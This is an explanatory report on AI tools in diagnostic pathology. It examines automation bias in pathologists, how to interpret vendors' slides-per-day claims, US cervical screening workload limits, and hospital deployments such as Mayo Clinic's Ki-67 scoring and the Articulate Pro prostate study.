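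Scores can also shift while agreement stays the same. In *AI for Breast Cancer Analysis* (Salman, Oktay and colleagues, 2026), four pathologists from one hospital group scored 296 breast cancers, first in their usual way and then with Aiforia's software. The report's chapter *Literature Comparison & Extended Statistical Methods* gives an ICC for Ki-67 of 0.939 without AI and 0.937 with it. Yet the scores rose by an average of 5.9 points with the software. Of the readings below 20%, 28% moved to 20% or above, while only 1% of the higher readings fell below 20%. The number of readings classed as luminal B nearly doubled.

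The unaided scores may have been too low, as they were in the study by Dy and colleagues, in which case the rise was a correction. Another possibility, raised by Salman and colleagues, is that pathologists who see all the positive cells highlighted overcorrect upwards. The program itself may not score too high, since in a separate study Aiforia's software gave a median of 10.8% where pathologists estimated 20%. Without an independent count, neither explanation can be ruled out.

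In studies that have an independent reference, agreement and accuracy can improve together. In *Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology*, two readers graded how many cells were visibly dividing. With AI, their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.48 to 0.67, and their accuracy against an expert consensus rose from 62% to 76% for one reader and from 64% to 78% for the other.

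### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured it in 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in H&E images of breast or bowel cancer, which laboratories need to know before some genetic tests. Each person judged 20 images unaided, then judged them again at least two weeks later with a program's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

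The program was a real one, trained only on breast cancer. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on many of the others. Even so, it reduced the readers' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it.

The program made estimates more accurate on average, but it caused more errors than it corrected at a cut-off of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 aided readings, people moved their estimate across the cut-off to match the program. This corrected a mistake in 29 readings and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38.

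Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful changes as an automation bias rate of 7%, but they divide by all 560 readings, including those in which the program was right and so could not have misled anyone. If the program's score had fallen on the wrong side of the cut-off for 4 of the 20 images, for example, it would have been wrong in 112 readings, and the rate would be 34%. But some people would have changed their answers on a second look anyway, and a group that read the images twice without AI would have shown how many.

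There were 19 harmful changes both with and without the countdown, but the average error in those readings was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without it. The researchers estimated that, for the same first opinion, when the program's estimate was 10 points higher, the final answer was 4.1 points higher without time pressure and 4.8 points higher with it. More experienced people relied on the program less.

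A program can also do harm by reinforcing a mistake someone has already made. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) used the same experiment in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* and found that people relied more on wrong advice when it resembled their own earlier mistake, and that they became more confident. Counting only changed answers would miss this. The setting may also have affected the results. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) note that people may have taken less care than they would with a real patient, and that a countdown is not the same as a heavy workload.

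Detecting invasion is a more serious test, because a missed cancer can delay treatment. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight French pathologists read 115 throat biopsies with and without AI, in random order and at least two weeks apart. Two experts outside the group had set the reference diagnoses.

With AI, the share of invasive cancers that the pathologists found rose from 82.7% to 88.8%. Across 312 readings of slides with invasive cancer, they missed the cancer in about 35 instead of 54. The software had also missed it in 19 of the 35, including five in which the pathologist had found the cancer when working alone. The software therefore prevented more misses than it caused, although eight readers are too few to measure the benefit precisely.

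All the cancers that both the software and a pathologist missed were on six slides, and the software had displayed a low confidence score for each slide. Less experienced pathologists followed the software anyway, in some cases accepting that the tissue was normal or only slightly abnormal. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that a tutorial and a written guide were not enough, and suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence results.

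### Study designs that reveal automation bias

Average accuracy across all slides can hide automation bias, so a study should report pathologists' accuracy with the software separately for cases the software got right and cases it got wrong. *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* reported both for liver cancer.

| Cases | Unaided accuracy | With AI, when it was right | With AI, when it was wrong |
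|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 92% | 98% | 65% |
| Hardest | 76% | 95% | 31% |

These figures show how accurate a program must be before it helps. If it is right in a share q of the hardest cases, the pathologists' accuracy with its help is 0.95q + 0.31(1 − q). This exceeds their unaided 76% only if q is above about 0.70. In the easier cases, where pathologists already do well alone, the program must be right about 80% of the time to improve their accuracy.

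The table may exaggerate the harm, because the cases the software got wrong were probably difficult for people too. A fairer comparison would use the pathologists' unaided accuracy on those same cases.

A good program may make too few mistakes to study, so researchers can introduce some deliberately. Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues (2020), in *Are fast labeling methods reliable?*, showed ten experts images of dog tumours on which dividing cells were already marked. The researchers had removed a fifth of the correct marks and added the same number of false ones. They grouped the false marks by how convincing they looked, and the experts left 71% to 84% of them in place, depending on the group. The same experts had marked only 14% to 26% of those cells when working from scratch.

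The experts were nevertheless much more accurate overall with the marks than without them, and they worked three times as fast. This was partly inevitable, because most of the marks came directly from the reference standard. In an easier task, telling apart cell types that look clearly different, the experts corrected 78% of the planted errors.

Readers who know that a program makes many mistakes may be more careful than they would be in practice. To avoid this, a mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* began with ten correct suggestions to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

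Planted errors should also resemble the software's real ones, which are often systematic. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, volunteers judged whether simulated tissue had more dark or light cells. The fictitious AI gave wrong advice every time the ratio was 40 to 60, and was right about every other ratio. A Ki-67 study could similarly add 7 percentage points to every software score between 14% and 19%, which would push them all past a 20% cut-off. Researchers should do this only with stored slides, so that no false score can reach a patient's record. They also need to plant enough errors, because even if a pathologist rejects all 20, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 16%.

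Another approach is to record each reader's opinion immediately before revealing the software's answer. Any change is then much easier to attribute to the software than one made weeks later. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* used this method with X-ray images. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong. But readers who have just committed to an answer may defend it more stubbornly than those who see the software's score from the start. A hospital that plans to show the score from the start therefore needs evidence from readers who used it that way.

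## How to read a claim of slides processed per day

Vendors and hospitals often describe the speed of AI pathology software as a number of slides processed per day. "Processed" can refer to any of four quantities, each with its own limit:

| Quantity | What usually limits it |
|---|---|
| Slides scanned | Scanners and the staff who load them |
| Slides analysed by the software | Computing power |
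| Slides reviewed by a pathologist | Pathologists' time |
| Cases reported | The slowest step in the whole process |

A case often includes several slides, so a hospital that scans 5,000 slides in a day might report only 1,000 cases.

Throughput is the number of slides or cases that pass a stated step in a stated time. Workload is the amount of work a person does in a given period, which depends on the number of slides and how long each one takes.

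### Why the slowest step matters most

Suppose a laboratory can prepare 900 slides a day, scan 1,200 and analyse 20,000 by computer, but its pathologists can review only 800. Its output is 800 slides a day, and if it prepares 900, the backlog grows by 100 a day. A computer twice as fast would not raise output. If software helped the pathologists review 1,000 slides a day, output would rise only to 900, because preparation would then be the slowest step.

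Throughput also differs from turnaround time, which runs from a sample's arrival to the final report, including the time the sample spends waiting. Hands-on time covers only the minutes staff spend working on the sample.

In *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show the difference with figures from their laboratory in Dallas, which began using Hologic's Genius system. The system's AI picks out cells from cervical screening slides for staff to examine.

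| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews by all screeners per day | 748 | 758 | +1% |
| Cases per screener per day | 74.5 | 94.7 | +27% |
| Average turnaround for negative results | 78.7 hours | 64.9 hours | −18% |

The laboratory did about the same amount of screening with fewer people. A vendor could truthfully describe the gain as 1%, 27% or 54%. The 54% is the average increase among eight screeners who worked there both before and after the change, but four of them were new to the job and might have become faster anyway.

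A screener who reads 95 cases in an eight-hour day spends about five minutes on each, so most of the 65-hour turnaround was spent on waiting or other steps. Faster screening can shorten the turnaround only if the next step can keep up. Pathologists in Dallas had to review 145 cases a day instead of 106, partly because screeners found more abnormalities. The study had no biopsy results to confirm the extra findings, and one of its authors works for Hologic.

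Hands-on time can matter even when the total is modest. An earlier study at the same laboratory, *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Lemeshev and colleagues, 2025), found that the older workflow needed more than five hours of hands-on time a day, at fixed times. Because the times are fixed, the task can keep someone from other work for much longer than five hours.

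### Claims about RuiPath and Ruijin Hospital

Ruijin Hospital's figure of 5,000 to 6,000 slides a day, which 千龙网 reported in June 2026, refers to scanning. It does not measure how many slides the RuiPath model analyses or how many cases the hospital's pathologists report.

Huawei's *Saving lives one slide at a time* reports a much higher rate for the same hospital, whose storage system reads 1,000 slide images per second. At that rate, it could read a day's slides in about six seconds. The figure may be useful to an engineer, but it has almost no bearing on when a patient gets a result.

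The time doctors spend per patient is more informative than the number of slides processed per day. *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, states that RuiPath needs only seconds of computing per slide. With RuiPath, the first doctor at Ruijin spends 10 to 15 minutes per patient, down from 20 to 40, and a second doctor spends 10 minutes, down from 15 to 30. Together they need 20 to 25 minutes instead of 35 to 70.

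If these times are accurate, the saving is large, but the doctors' work still takes far longer than the computing. Suppose the hospital's 5,000 slides a day came from 1,000 patients. If two doctors spent a combined 20 to 25 minutes on each patient, the reading would take 333 to 417 hours a day, which is eight hours of work for each of 42 to 52 people.

A partner in the project makes a bolder claim. 中华网's promotional article *AI赋能精准医疗，华为云携手衡道医学打通病理“最后一公里”* (August 2026) describes a product that the pathology company 衡道医学 (Hengdao) offers with Huawei. It reports that reading time per case fell from 20 minutes to 2 and gives the efficiency gain as 80%.

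The percentage does not match the times. Going from 20 minutes to 2 is a 90% reduction in time per case, or a 900% increase in cases read per hour. An 80% reduction in time would leave 4 minutes per case, while an 80% increase in cases per hour would leave about 11 minutes.

Hengdao's 2 minutes are also hard to reconcile with the ITU's 10 to 15 minutes for the first doctor, since Hengdao's system incorporates RuiPath. The ITU's figure includes editing the report, while Hengdao's may cover only looking at the images. Huawei says producing a report takes 10 minutes instead of 40. A hospital would have to ask which tasks each figure includes and how complicated the cases were.

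The article also says the AI's diagnostic accuracy can reach 90%. If that is the share of cases it diagnoses correctly, it gets at least one case in ten wrong, and a pathologist with 2 minutes per case would have to catch those errors.

### A Ki-67 result in under two seconds

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence scale-invariant feature transform algorithm-based system to improve the calculation accuracy*, tested a program that finds breast cancer on an H&E slide, aligns that slide with a neighbouring Ki-67 slide and counts the positive nuclei. They report that each Ki-67 result took less than 2 seconds and that the program evaluated 771 pairs of slides in about an hour, which is about 4.7 seconds per pair. At 2 seconds each, the pairs would have taken about 26 minutes.

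The paper does not explain the difference. The shorter time may exclude some steps, such as loading the images. Another passage gives less than 1 second per pair, but that covers only finding the tumour and aligning the two images, before the program counts any nuclei. None of these figures includes staining, scanning or a pathologist's check.

The hour also covers only slides that passed quality control. According to the text, the researchers removed 43 of 900 slides, but according to the flow diagram, they removed 43 cases. Only the diagram fits the other numbers, because removing 43 of the 300 cases leaves 257, and three pairs of slides from each make 771 pairs. The exclusion rate was therefore about 14%, not 5%.

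Xie and colleagues report an accuracy of 91.5%, but they counted a result as correct if it was within 10 percentage points of the pathologists' score. A result of 29% would therefore have counted as correct for a tumour the pathologists scored at 20%. The researchers write that for scores below 20%, the difference should be no more than 5 points when it affects treatment. Two of them work for Lensee, the company whose system they tested.

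The program's developers compare it with an earlier one that took 23 minutes and 19 seconds to process ten slides, or 140 seconds each. For most hospitals the difference would not matter. A hospital that tests 3,000 tumours a year has about 12 per working day. At one slide per tumour, the slower program would need 28 minutes a day and the faster one about a minute, and either could run while the pathologist did other work.

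### How much time a faster count saves

Speeding up one task saves time only on that task. Suppose a pathologist spends 10 minutes on a case, including 2 minutes counting Ki-67, and software cuts the count to 30 seconds. Counting is now four times as fast, but the case takes 8.5 minutes instead of 10, a saving of 15%. In general:

Share of case time saved = f × (1 − 1 ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the total time that the task used to take, and s is how many times faster the task has become. In the example, f is 0.2 and s is 4, so the saving is 0.15, or 15% of the total time, and even an instant count would save only 20%.

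If the pathologist spends the saved time on more cases, throughput rises by about 18%, from 6 cases an hour to just over 7. But many cases do not need a Ki-67 score. If one case in five needs one, and all cases used to take 10 minutes, the pathologist saves 3% of the day.

Software also creates work when its results are wrong. Suppose it analyses 3,000 slides a day and 2% of them need a correction that takes 3 minutes. Those 60 corrections take 3 hours, an average of 3.6 seconds for each of the 3,000 slides, so the software must save more than that per slide to be worthwhile. If 5% of slides need correction, the corrections take 7.5 hours.

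This calculation assumes someone already knows which 60 slides are wrong. If a pathologist has to look at every result for 10 seconds to find them, the search takes 8.3 hours, almost three times as long as the corrections. Checking only the slides that the software marks as doubtful would be quicker but would miss errors in the others.

### The limits on cervical screening in the United States

People who screen cervical samples look for a few abnormal cells among thousands of normal ones. Since 2003, when the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, they have worked with machines that choose which parts of a slide to show them. The system selects 22 small areas (fields of view) on each slide. If the screener sees nothing abnormal in them, the slide can be reported as negative without anyone examining the rest. Otherwise, the screener examines the whole slide.

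US federal regulations, published in the eCFR, limit how many slides a person may screen. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, or examine 100 in less than an eight-hour workday. Someone who screens for four hours may examine 50. Laboratories may not use the 100-slide maximum as a performance target. A supervisor must set a limit for each person based on accuracy and review it at least every six months.

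Birdsong (2012) told a federal advisory committee that a limit was clearly necessary, but that there had been no robust data to support setting it at 100 slides per day. The limit applies to samples of loose cells, not to the tissue slides that pathologists use for Ki-67 and TIL scores.

#### How machine-assisted slides count

The FDA originally allowed up to 200 slides a day with the imaging system. *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) reports that the supporting data included a rate of 320 slides a day that nobody had achieved, calculated by multiplying the fastest hourly rate by eight. The highest average, 230 slides a day, was also scaled up to eight hours, from someone who screened for only 4.5 hours a day and completed about 129 slides. Such extrapolation ignores fatigue. A vendor that times its software for an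 hour and multiplies by 24 similarly ignores breakdowns and pauses between batches.

Laboratories counted machine-assisted slides in different ways, so in 2010 the FDA issued a standard method for counting them. Gutierrez (2016), in *Cytology Workload Issues*, converts it into minutes per slide by dividing an eight-hour day by 100 slides.

| What the screener examines | Counts as | Equivalent time |
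|---|---|---|
| Selected fields only | 0.5 slides | 2.4 minutes |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

The day's weighted total may not exceed 100. A screener who needed to look only at the selected fields could examine 200 slides, because each would count as 0.5. If a quarter of the slides also needed a full examination, the average slide would count as 0.75 and the maximum would be 133. The number of slides allowed therefore depends on how many patients' slides need a full examination.

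The times used to set these weights are approximate. Gutierrez notes that the studies used for approval recorded each person's hours and slide totals, but not the time spent on each slide. He proposed giving each screener an individual weight, which the system would update from their recent performance.

#### What happened when screeners worked faster

Elsheikh and colleagues tested how speed affected three screeners in Indianapolis. For three weeks the screeners worked at their usual pace. For the next three they went as fast as they felt was safe, and for the final two they aimed to go about 15% faster still. Colleagues rechecked every slide.

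| Measure | Usual pace | Final two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| False-negative fraction | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The false-negative fraction, which measures missed abnormalities, nearly doubled, but with only 11 and 21 missed slides the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The paper also gives two conflicting totals for abnormal slides in the final phase. The figures for individual screeners add up to 267 of 3,107 slides (8.6%), which is still a statistically significant fall from 10.4%. The combined table gives 300 (9.7%), a fall that could be due to chance.

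The interviews support the researchers' conclusion that speed harmed accuracy. The screeners said they had stopped looking beyond the 22 selected fields and ignored subtle changes that would normally have prompted a full examination. They did not think they could work at that pace routinely.

Under the FDA's counting method, the usual pace comes to about 66 slides a day and the fastest to about 83. The screeners therefore stayed well within the limit of 100 while they found fewer abnormalities. If they had kept examining 25.2% of slides in full, the fastest pace would have counted as 89. The method therefore records a lighter workload when screeners skip full examinations they should have done.

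Three screeners in one laboratory are weak evidence alone, but other studies support the same conclusion. In a review that Elsheikh summarises, the imaging system improved detection of high-grade abnormalities at 60 to 103 slides a day but not at higher workloads. As Elsheikh (2012) pointed out to the advisory committee, workload studies counted every slide as one, so 100 slides in those studies can be half as much work as 100 slides counted by the FDA's method.

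CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, published a professional recommendation that laboratories should average no more than 70 slides per screener per day, counted by the FDA's method. If a quarter of the slides need a full examination, this limit equals 93 actual slides.

New York is stricter than the federal government on cervical and other gynaecological samples, with a basic limit of 80 slides a day. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposes raising this to 100, but only over at least eight hours spent examining slides. Breaks and other duties would no longer count towards the eight hours.

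#### Lessons for Ki-67 and infiltration software

Newer software selects individual cells. The Genius system normally shows 30 images per slide and can show more on request. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm* (2024), users must look at the whole gallery before reaching a conclusion and go back to the glass slide if they are uncertain. The manufacturer, Hologic (2024), advises each laboratory to set individual workload limits for its users.

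Software that picks a Ki-67 hot spot or marks possible invasion also directs a pathologist's attention to part of a slide. The limit of 100 slides a day would not transfer, because checking a Ki-67 score is a different task from searching for a rare abnormal cell. A hospital could still adopt the principle by timing quick checks and full rescoring separately, setting each pathologist's limit from measured accuracy, and having someone rescore a sample of accepted results without the software. Similarly, US laboratories already re-examine at least 10% of negative cervical cases.

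### The case for high machine capacity

High machine capacity can still be useful, especially where pathologists are few. According to the 中华网 article, China has fewer than 20,000 registered pathologists and a shortage of more than 100,000. 郑 (2026), in *拱墅算力拼图|病理AI，拱墅破局！这家企业重新定义病理诊断的速度和质量*, reports a shortage of more than 140,000, with about 70% of pathologists working in the top tier of hospitals. Many smaller hospitals have one or two pathologists, or none.

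According to 郑, more than 350 million Chinese women need a cervical screening test every three to five years, or about 70 to 117 million tests a year. Even if each person read the US maximum of 100 slides a day for 250 days a year, the screening would occupy 2,800 to 4,700 people full-time.

The company that 郑 describes, 91360, makes software that takes up to 60 seconds to analyse a slide and circle suspicious cells. One copy could analyse 400 slides overnight in under seven hours. A pathologist could then begin the day with the slides most likely to show cancer. This would shorten the wait for the patients who most need an answer, even if the total number of reports stayed the same. One central computer could do this for many small hospitals if they had scanners.

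The company also says that a doctor can now review almost six slides in the time one used to take, and that patients get results within 3 days instead of one to two weeks. If a slide previously took 5 minutes, a sixfold gain would cut that to 50 seconds, and one person could check 400 slides in under six hours instead of 33. That would make a great difference to a hospital with one pathologist.

It would also be much more than the US counting method allows, which is at most a doubling. Whether it is safe depends on what the doctor does in those 50 seconds. The article says in one place that doctors examine the whole slide, and in another that they can concentrate on the areas the software has marked. It reports that doctors using the software in its approval trial had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 94.1%, but not how many slides were abnormal or how fast the doctors worked.

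A doctor must still sign every report. Where there is no pathologist, fast software helps only if someone elsewhere has time to review the images.

### What a usable claim must state

A hospital can use a claim about speed to plan staffing and equipment only if the claim specifies:

- **Unit:** whether it counts slides, pairs of slides or cases, and which step they have completed.
- **Case mix:** the types of specimen, the number of slides per case and the share that need the score in question.
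- **Hardware:** the number and model of scanners and computers, and the scanning resolution.
- **Hours:** how long the system ran, and whether the daily figure comes from a full day or a shorter test.
- **Human review:** how many people checked the results, how long they took, and whether they looked at whole slides or only selected areas.
- **Failures:** how many slides the software could not score, and how many results people had to correct.
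- **Repeat scans:** how many slides needed one, and whether the total counts those slides twice.
- **Accuracy:** how often the final results were right when people worked at the advertised speed.

A throughput claim can give most of the details a hospital needs in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "In 20 working days, one scanner and one server handled 2,400 Ki-67 slides from 2,000 breast cancer cases. We scanned 4% of slides twice but counted them once, and scored 3% by hand. Three pathologists took an average of 70 seconds to check each of the other results, and changed 5% of them. When a colleague rescored 240 slides without the software, 94% stayed on the same side of the 20% cut-off." The example omits the scanner's model and resolution and the hours the system ran each day, but a hospital could calculate from it that the checks took about 2.3 hours of pathologists' time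 per working day.

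## What hospitals using these tools have reported

Few hospitals that use AI in routine work have published figures like those in the example, and hospital reports vary greatly in how much they can prove. Press statements mostly describe what a hospital expects, and a case report describes one department's experience without a comparison. Parallel running, in which the software and the usual method score the same cases, shows how often the two differ. A before-and-after audit compares a period without the software to a later period with it. Only a trial that randomly assigns cases or weeks to AI can reliably separate the software's effect from other changes.

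### Ki-67 scoring at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota scores Ki-67 with a model built on Aiforia's platform. Its staff reported on 1,877 breast cancers in a conference abstract published in March 2026. According to Aiforia, 93% of the cases needed no manual edits by pathologists, leaving about 130 that did, and the model performed consistently across types of invasive breast cancer.

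The 93% is how often pathologists accepted the result, which may differ from how often the result was correct. Aiforia's summary of the Mayo abstract does not mention an independent count, which the Bern study also lacked. The summary also omits the number of failed slides and the size of the corrections, so an edited case could be one where the pathologist trimmed a stray patch of normal tissue or one where they changed a tumour's score from 28% to 12%.

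Before the launch, Rosario and colleagues compared the model with Mayo's previous image-analysis test on 62 cases and found a correlation of 0.97. Reviewers also checked how well the model had found the tumour on 62 whole slides. They saw no significant errors on 44 and minor ones on 13. On three slides the errors could noticeably change the index, and on two they would put the patient in the wrong category.

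If pathologists corrected only those last five slides, they would edit 8% of cases, close to the 7% edited in routine use. The 93% is therefore believable, but it does not show whether pathologists catch the errors that matter most. At a rate of 2 in 62, the software would put about 60 of the 1,877 patients in the wrong category before anyone checked. With so few test cases, the true number could plausibly range from 17 to about 200.

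According to Mayo Clinic's *Ki-67(MIB-1), Breast, Quantitative Immunohistochemistry, Automated*, a technologist checks each result to confirm that the software has properly analysed at least 80% of the cancer, and a pathologist then reviews the slide and the data. The 80% rule allows a substantial error, which the pathologist would have to notice. If the software finds an index of 15% but misses a fifth of the tumour's nuclei, and 40% of the missed nuclei are positive, the true index is 20%.

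The catalogue entry also lists a reporting time of 4 to 6 days, so a faster count would do little to shorten a patient's wait. Aiforia does not state whether the 1,877 cases include any that Mayo Clinic could not scan and had to score by hand.

### Fimlab and Harrogate

Fimlab, a Finnish laboratory company with 35 pathologists, uses Aiforia's programs for Ki-67 and four other breast cancer measurements. Goodpaster (2026) describes the process in *Unlocking diagnostic value at Fimlab with Aiforia® Breast Cancer Suite*, a company blog post. Once a slide has been scanned, the laboratory's main computer system requests an analysis. A pathologist then reviews the result in Aiforia's viewer, and the confirmed figures return to the laboratory system without retyping.

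Lasse Nieminen, a pathologist at Fimlab, reports that the software counts Ki-67 faster and more consistently than people can estimate it and reduces the need to consult colleagues. These are impressions from daily use, unsupported by measurements from Fimlab. The post's claim that AI cuts the time for analyses such as Ki-67 by "up to 54%" comes from Aiforia's own validation study.

Fimlab handles about 140,000 samples a year, of which about 2,100 are breast biopsies. If every biopsy needed a Ki-67 count that took 9 minutes, the median for the careful global method, and the software always cut that time by 54%, Fimlab would save about 170 hours a year, or roughly 5 hours per pathologist. Fewer typing errors and more consistent scores might be better reasons to use the software, but Fimlab would have to measure those too.

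The AI software in Harrogate, in northern England, scores HER2 but not Ki-67 or lymphocytes. Harrogate Informer's *Pioneering AI Technology Introduced at Harrogate NHS Trust* (2026) reports that a hospital charity raised £40,000 for the Roche scanner and software. The hospital expects quicker results and earlier treatment decisions, but in August 2026 it had only just installed the system and gave no timings or accuracy figures. Because the scanner and the AI arrived together, it would be unclear which of them had contributed to any later fall in reporting times.

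### Articulate Pro

The best-documented study of workload, Articulate Pro, concerns a different task. It tested Paige Prostate, which marks possible cancer in prostate biopsies and grades it from 1 to 5 by how aggressive it looks. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,613 cases from three English hospitals, 1,049 of them reported with AI. The study is registered as observational in the ISRCTN research register (*Driving improvements for prostate biopsy patients using Paige Prostate AI software*). Paige helped design the study and write the paper but did not analyse the data.

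The hospitals first recorded 564 cases without AI. In a later phase with 386 patients, pathologists at two of the hospitals locked in their own diagnosis before seeing the software's. In the final phase, with 604 cases, pathologists at all three hospitals could consult the software from the start.

Pathologists changed 21 of the 386 locked diagnoses (5.4%) after they saw the software's results, and 19 of these changes were to the grade. Specialists at the hospitals judged that five of the 21 changes could have affected the patient's care.

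The software accounts for only part of these changes. The study's rules required another stain or a colleague's opinion whenever the software disagreed substantially with the pathologist, which led to 142 reviews. Of the 19 cases with a new grade, the final grade matched the software's in only 9. In the other 10, it differed from both the software's grade and the pathologist's original one. A second look without AI would probably have changed some grades as well.

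The software also influenced pathologists before they saw its results. In one case where the diagnosis changed from benign to cancer, the pathologist had already noticed the suspicious spot and considered ordering another stain, but waited for the software's result. This case should not be counted as a cancer that the pathologist missed and the AI found.

To measure workload, Browning and colleagues compared the final phase with the first.

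| Hospital | Average turnaround, before and with AI | Adjusted change (95% interval) | Cases that needed extra immunohistochemistry, before and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 163 and 131 hours | −30 hours (−41 to −20) | 39% and 24% |
| B | 134 and 140 hours | +6 hours (−8 to +21) | 26% and 14% |
| C | 303 and 274 hours | −29 hours (−61 to +3) | 40% and 21% |

The fall in extra staining is the more convincing result because it was large at all three hospitals and remained after the researchers allowed for differences in diagnosis. Turnaround time clearly fell only at hospital A. At hospital B, a second pathologist routinely reports every case in time for the specialists' treatment-planning meeting, so the meeting date largely determines when the report is ready.

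Fewer stains cannot plausibly explain the whole improvement at hospital A. The share of cases needing them fell by about 15 percentage points, so each avoided request would have had to save about 200 hours to lower the average for all cases by 30 hours. That is longer than the average case took from start to finish. Pathologists may also have read cases faster, or something else may have changed. Browning and colleagues found no major changes in laboratory procedures, and hospital A had the same pathologists in both phases, so some other explanations are less likely.

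They estimate that if every report in the UK came a day sooner, patients would wait up to 100,000 fewer days in total. That would require other hospitals to respond as hospital A did, but hospital B responded differently.

The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) emphasises safety. The study provides some support for this, since the mix of diagnoses and grades did not change significantly after hospitals began using the software. But the phases with and without the software involved different patients, and errors in opposite directions could cancel out, leaving the mix similar. The researchers did not follow patients' long-term outcomes or have an expert panel check the diagnoses.

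#### What the pathologists thought

Eight of the 11 pathologists answered the final survey. All eight wanted to use the software for most or all of their cases, and six thought it could save time. Only one thought it might reduce requests for extra stains, although requests had fallen at every hospital. Three were concerned it might influence their grading, and three were not.

They found it most useful as support for a benign diagnosis, and all eight agreed that it did not generally miss suspicious areas. But in the phase with locked diagnoses, the software marked nothing in 54 cases, and the final diagnosis in 11 of these was cancer or a suspicious finding. Pathologists who took the absence of marks to mean a benign result would have been wrong in about one in five of these cases. Only two of the 11 were definite cancers, and the makers had not trained the software to recognise the suspicious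 category separately.

In the final phase the figure was 6 in 120, and none of the 6 was a definite cancer. The software may have had easier cases, or the pathologists may have been less inclined to call something suspicious after seeing that the software had marked nothing. The reference standard was the pathologist's final diagnosis with AI, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

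### Other reasons for a change in turnaround

An audit in Antwerp shows how easily ordinary variation can be mistaken for an effect of AI. In *Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory*, Deman, Broeckx and colleagues (2025) compared 528 prostate biopsies from 2023 with 526 from 2024, when the laboratory used a program from Ibex. They measured the time between a case's assignment to a pathologist and the first signed report.

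| Period | 2023, without AI | 2024, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1.65 days | 1.94 days |
| April to December | 2.09 days | 1.71 days |

Cases took about 7 hours longer in the first three months with AI, and about 9 hours less after that. Deman and colleagues attribute the initial rise to learning. They also acknowledge that more prostate specialists were on site in early 2023, which made that period unusually fast.

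In 2023, when nobody used AI, turnaround differed by nearly 11 hours between the two parts of the year, which is more than the 9-hour improvement in 2024. The full-year average fell by only about 4 hours from 2023 to 2024.

As in England, the evidence on stains is more consistent. The average number of extra stained slides per case fell from 2.98 to 2.26 in the first quarter and from 2.89 to 2.13 in the rest of the year. Deman and colleagues describe this as a reduction of about a third, but it is closer to a quarter. Belgian insurers pay for the stains but not for the AI, so the laboratory may have to pay for the software while the insurers keep the saving.

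Changes in the patients can also make results misleading. At hospital C in Articulate Pro, the share of biopsies taken through the skin behind the scrotum under local anaesthetic rose from 52% in the first phase to 86% in the last. The analysis adjusted for the diagnosis but not for the type of biopsy. The pathologists also changed, and two of the hospital's four in the final phase had not taken part in the first.

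Articulate Pro excluded 47 of 1,660 cases, 14 of them because of problems with the AI platform, but these exclusions are too few to change its main results.

### What carries over to Ki-67 and TIL scoring

The most consistent benefit of AI tools in prostate cancer, fewer extra stains, does not extend to Ki-67 or TIL scoring. Pathologists order extra stains in prostate cancer when they cannot tell from the H&E slide whether a small area is cancer. A Ki-67 score always requires its own stain. TIL software uses an H&E slide that the laboratory already has, so there is usually no stain to save. If the hospital did not previously score TILs, checking the software's result is extra work.

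The lesson from hospital B probably does apply here. Laboratories often test Ki-67 together with hormone receptors and HER2, and if the report waits for all the results, a faster Ki-67 count will not make it ready sooner. A hospital should therefore record both hands-on time and turnaround time.

Hospitals should also expect a slower start, as in Antwerp, and should not rely on pathologists' impressions of the software's effects. The pathologist who left a doubtful spot for the prostate software to judge could just as easily leave a doubtful tumour edge for Ki-67 software. Locking diagnoses, as in Articulate Pro, would work well for Ki-67 because a hospital could count how many patients crossed a cut-off after the pathologist saw the software's score. But the third hospital in that study stopped this phase after 11 cases because data entry took too long.

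### Trials that assign cases or weeks to AI

Two Dutch trials at UMC Utrecht made a fairer comparison. CONFIDENT-P tested Paige's software on prostate biopsies. CONFIDENT-B tested a program that looks for breast cancer in the sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes a tumour is likely to reach. Both trials used AI in some weeks and not others, and the same specialists read the cases throughout. Gradual changes in staffing or equipment would therefore affect both groups about equally.

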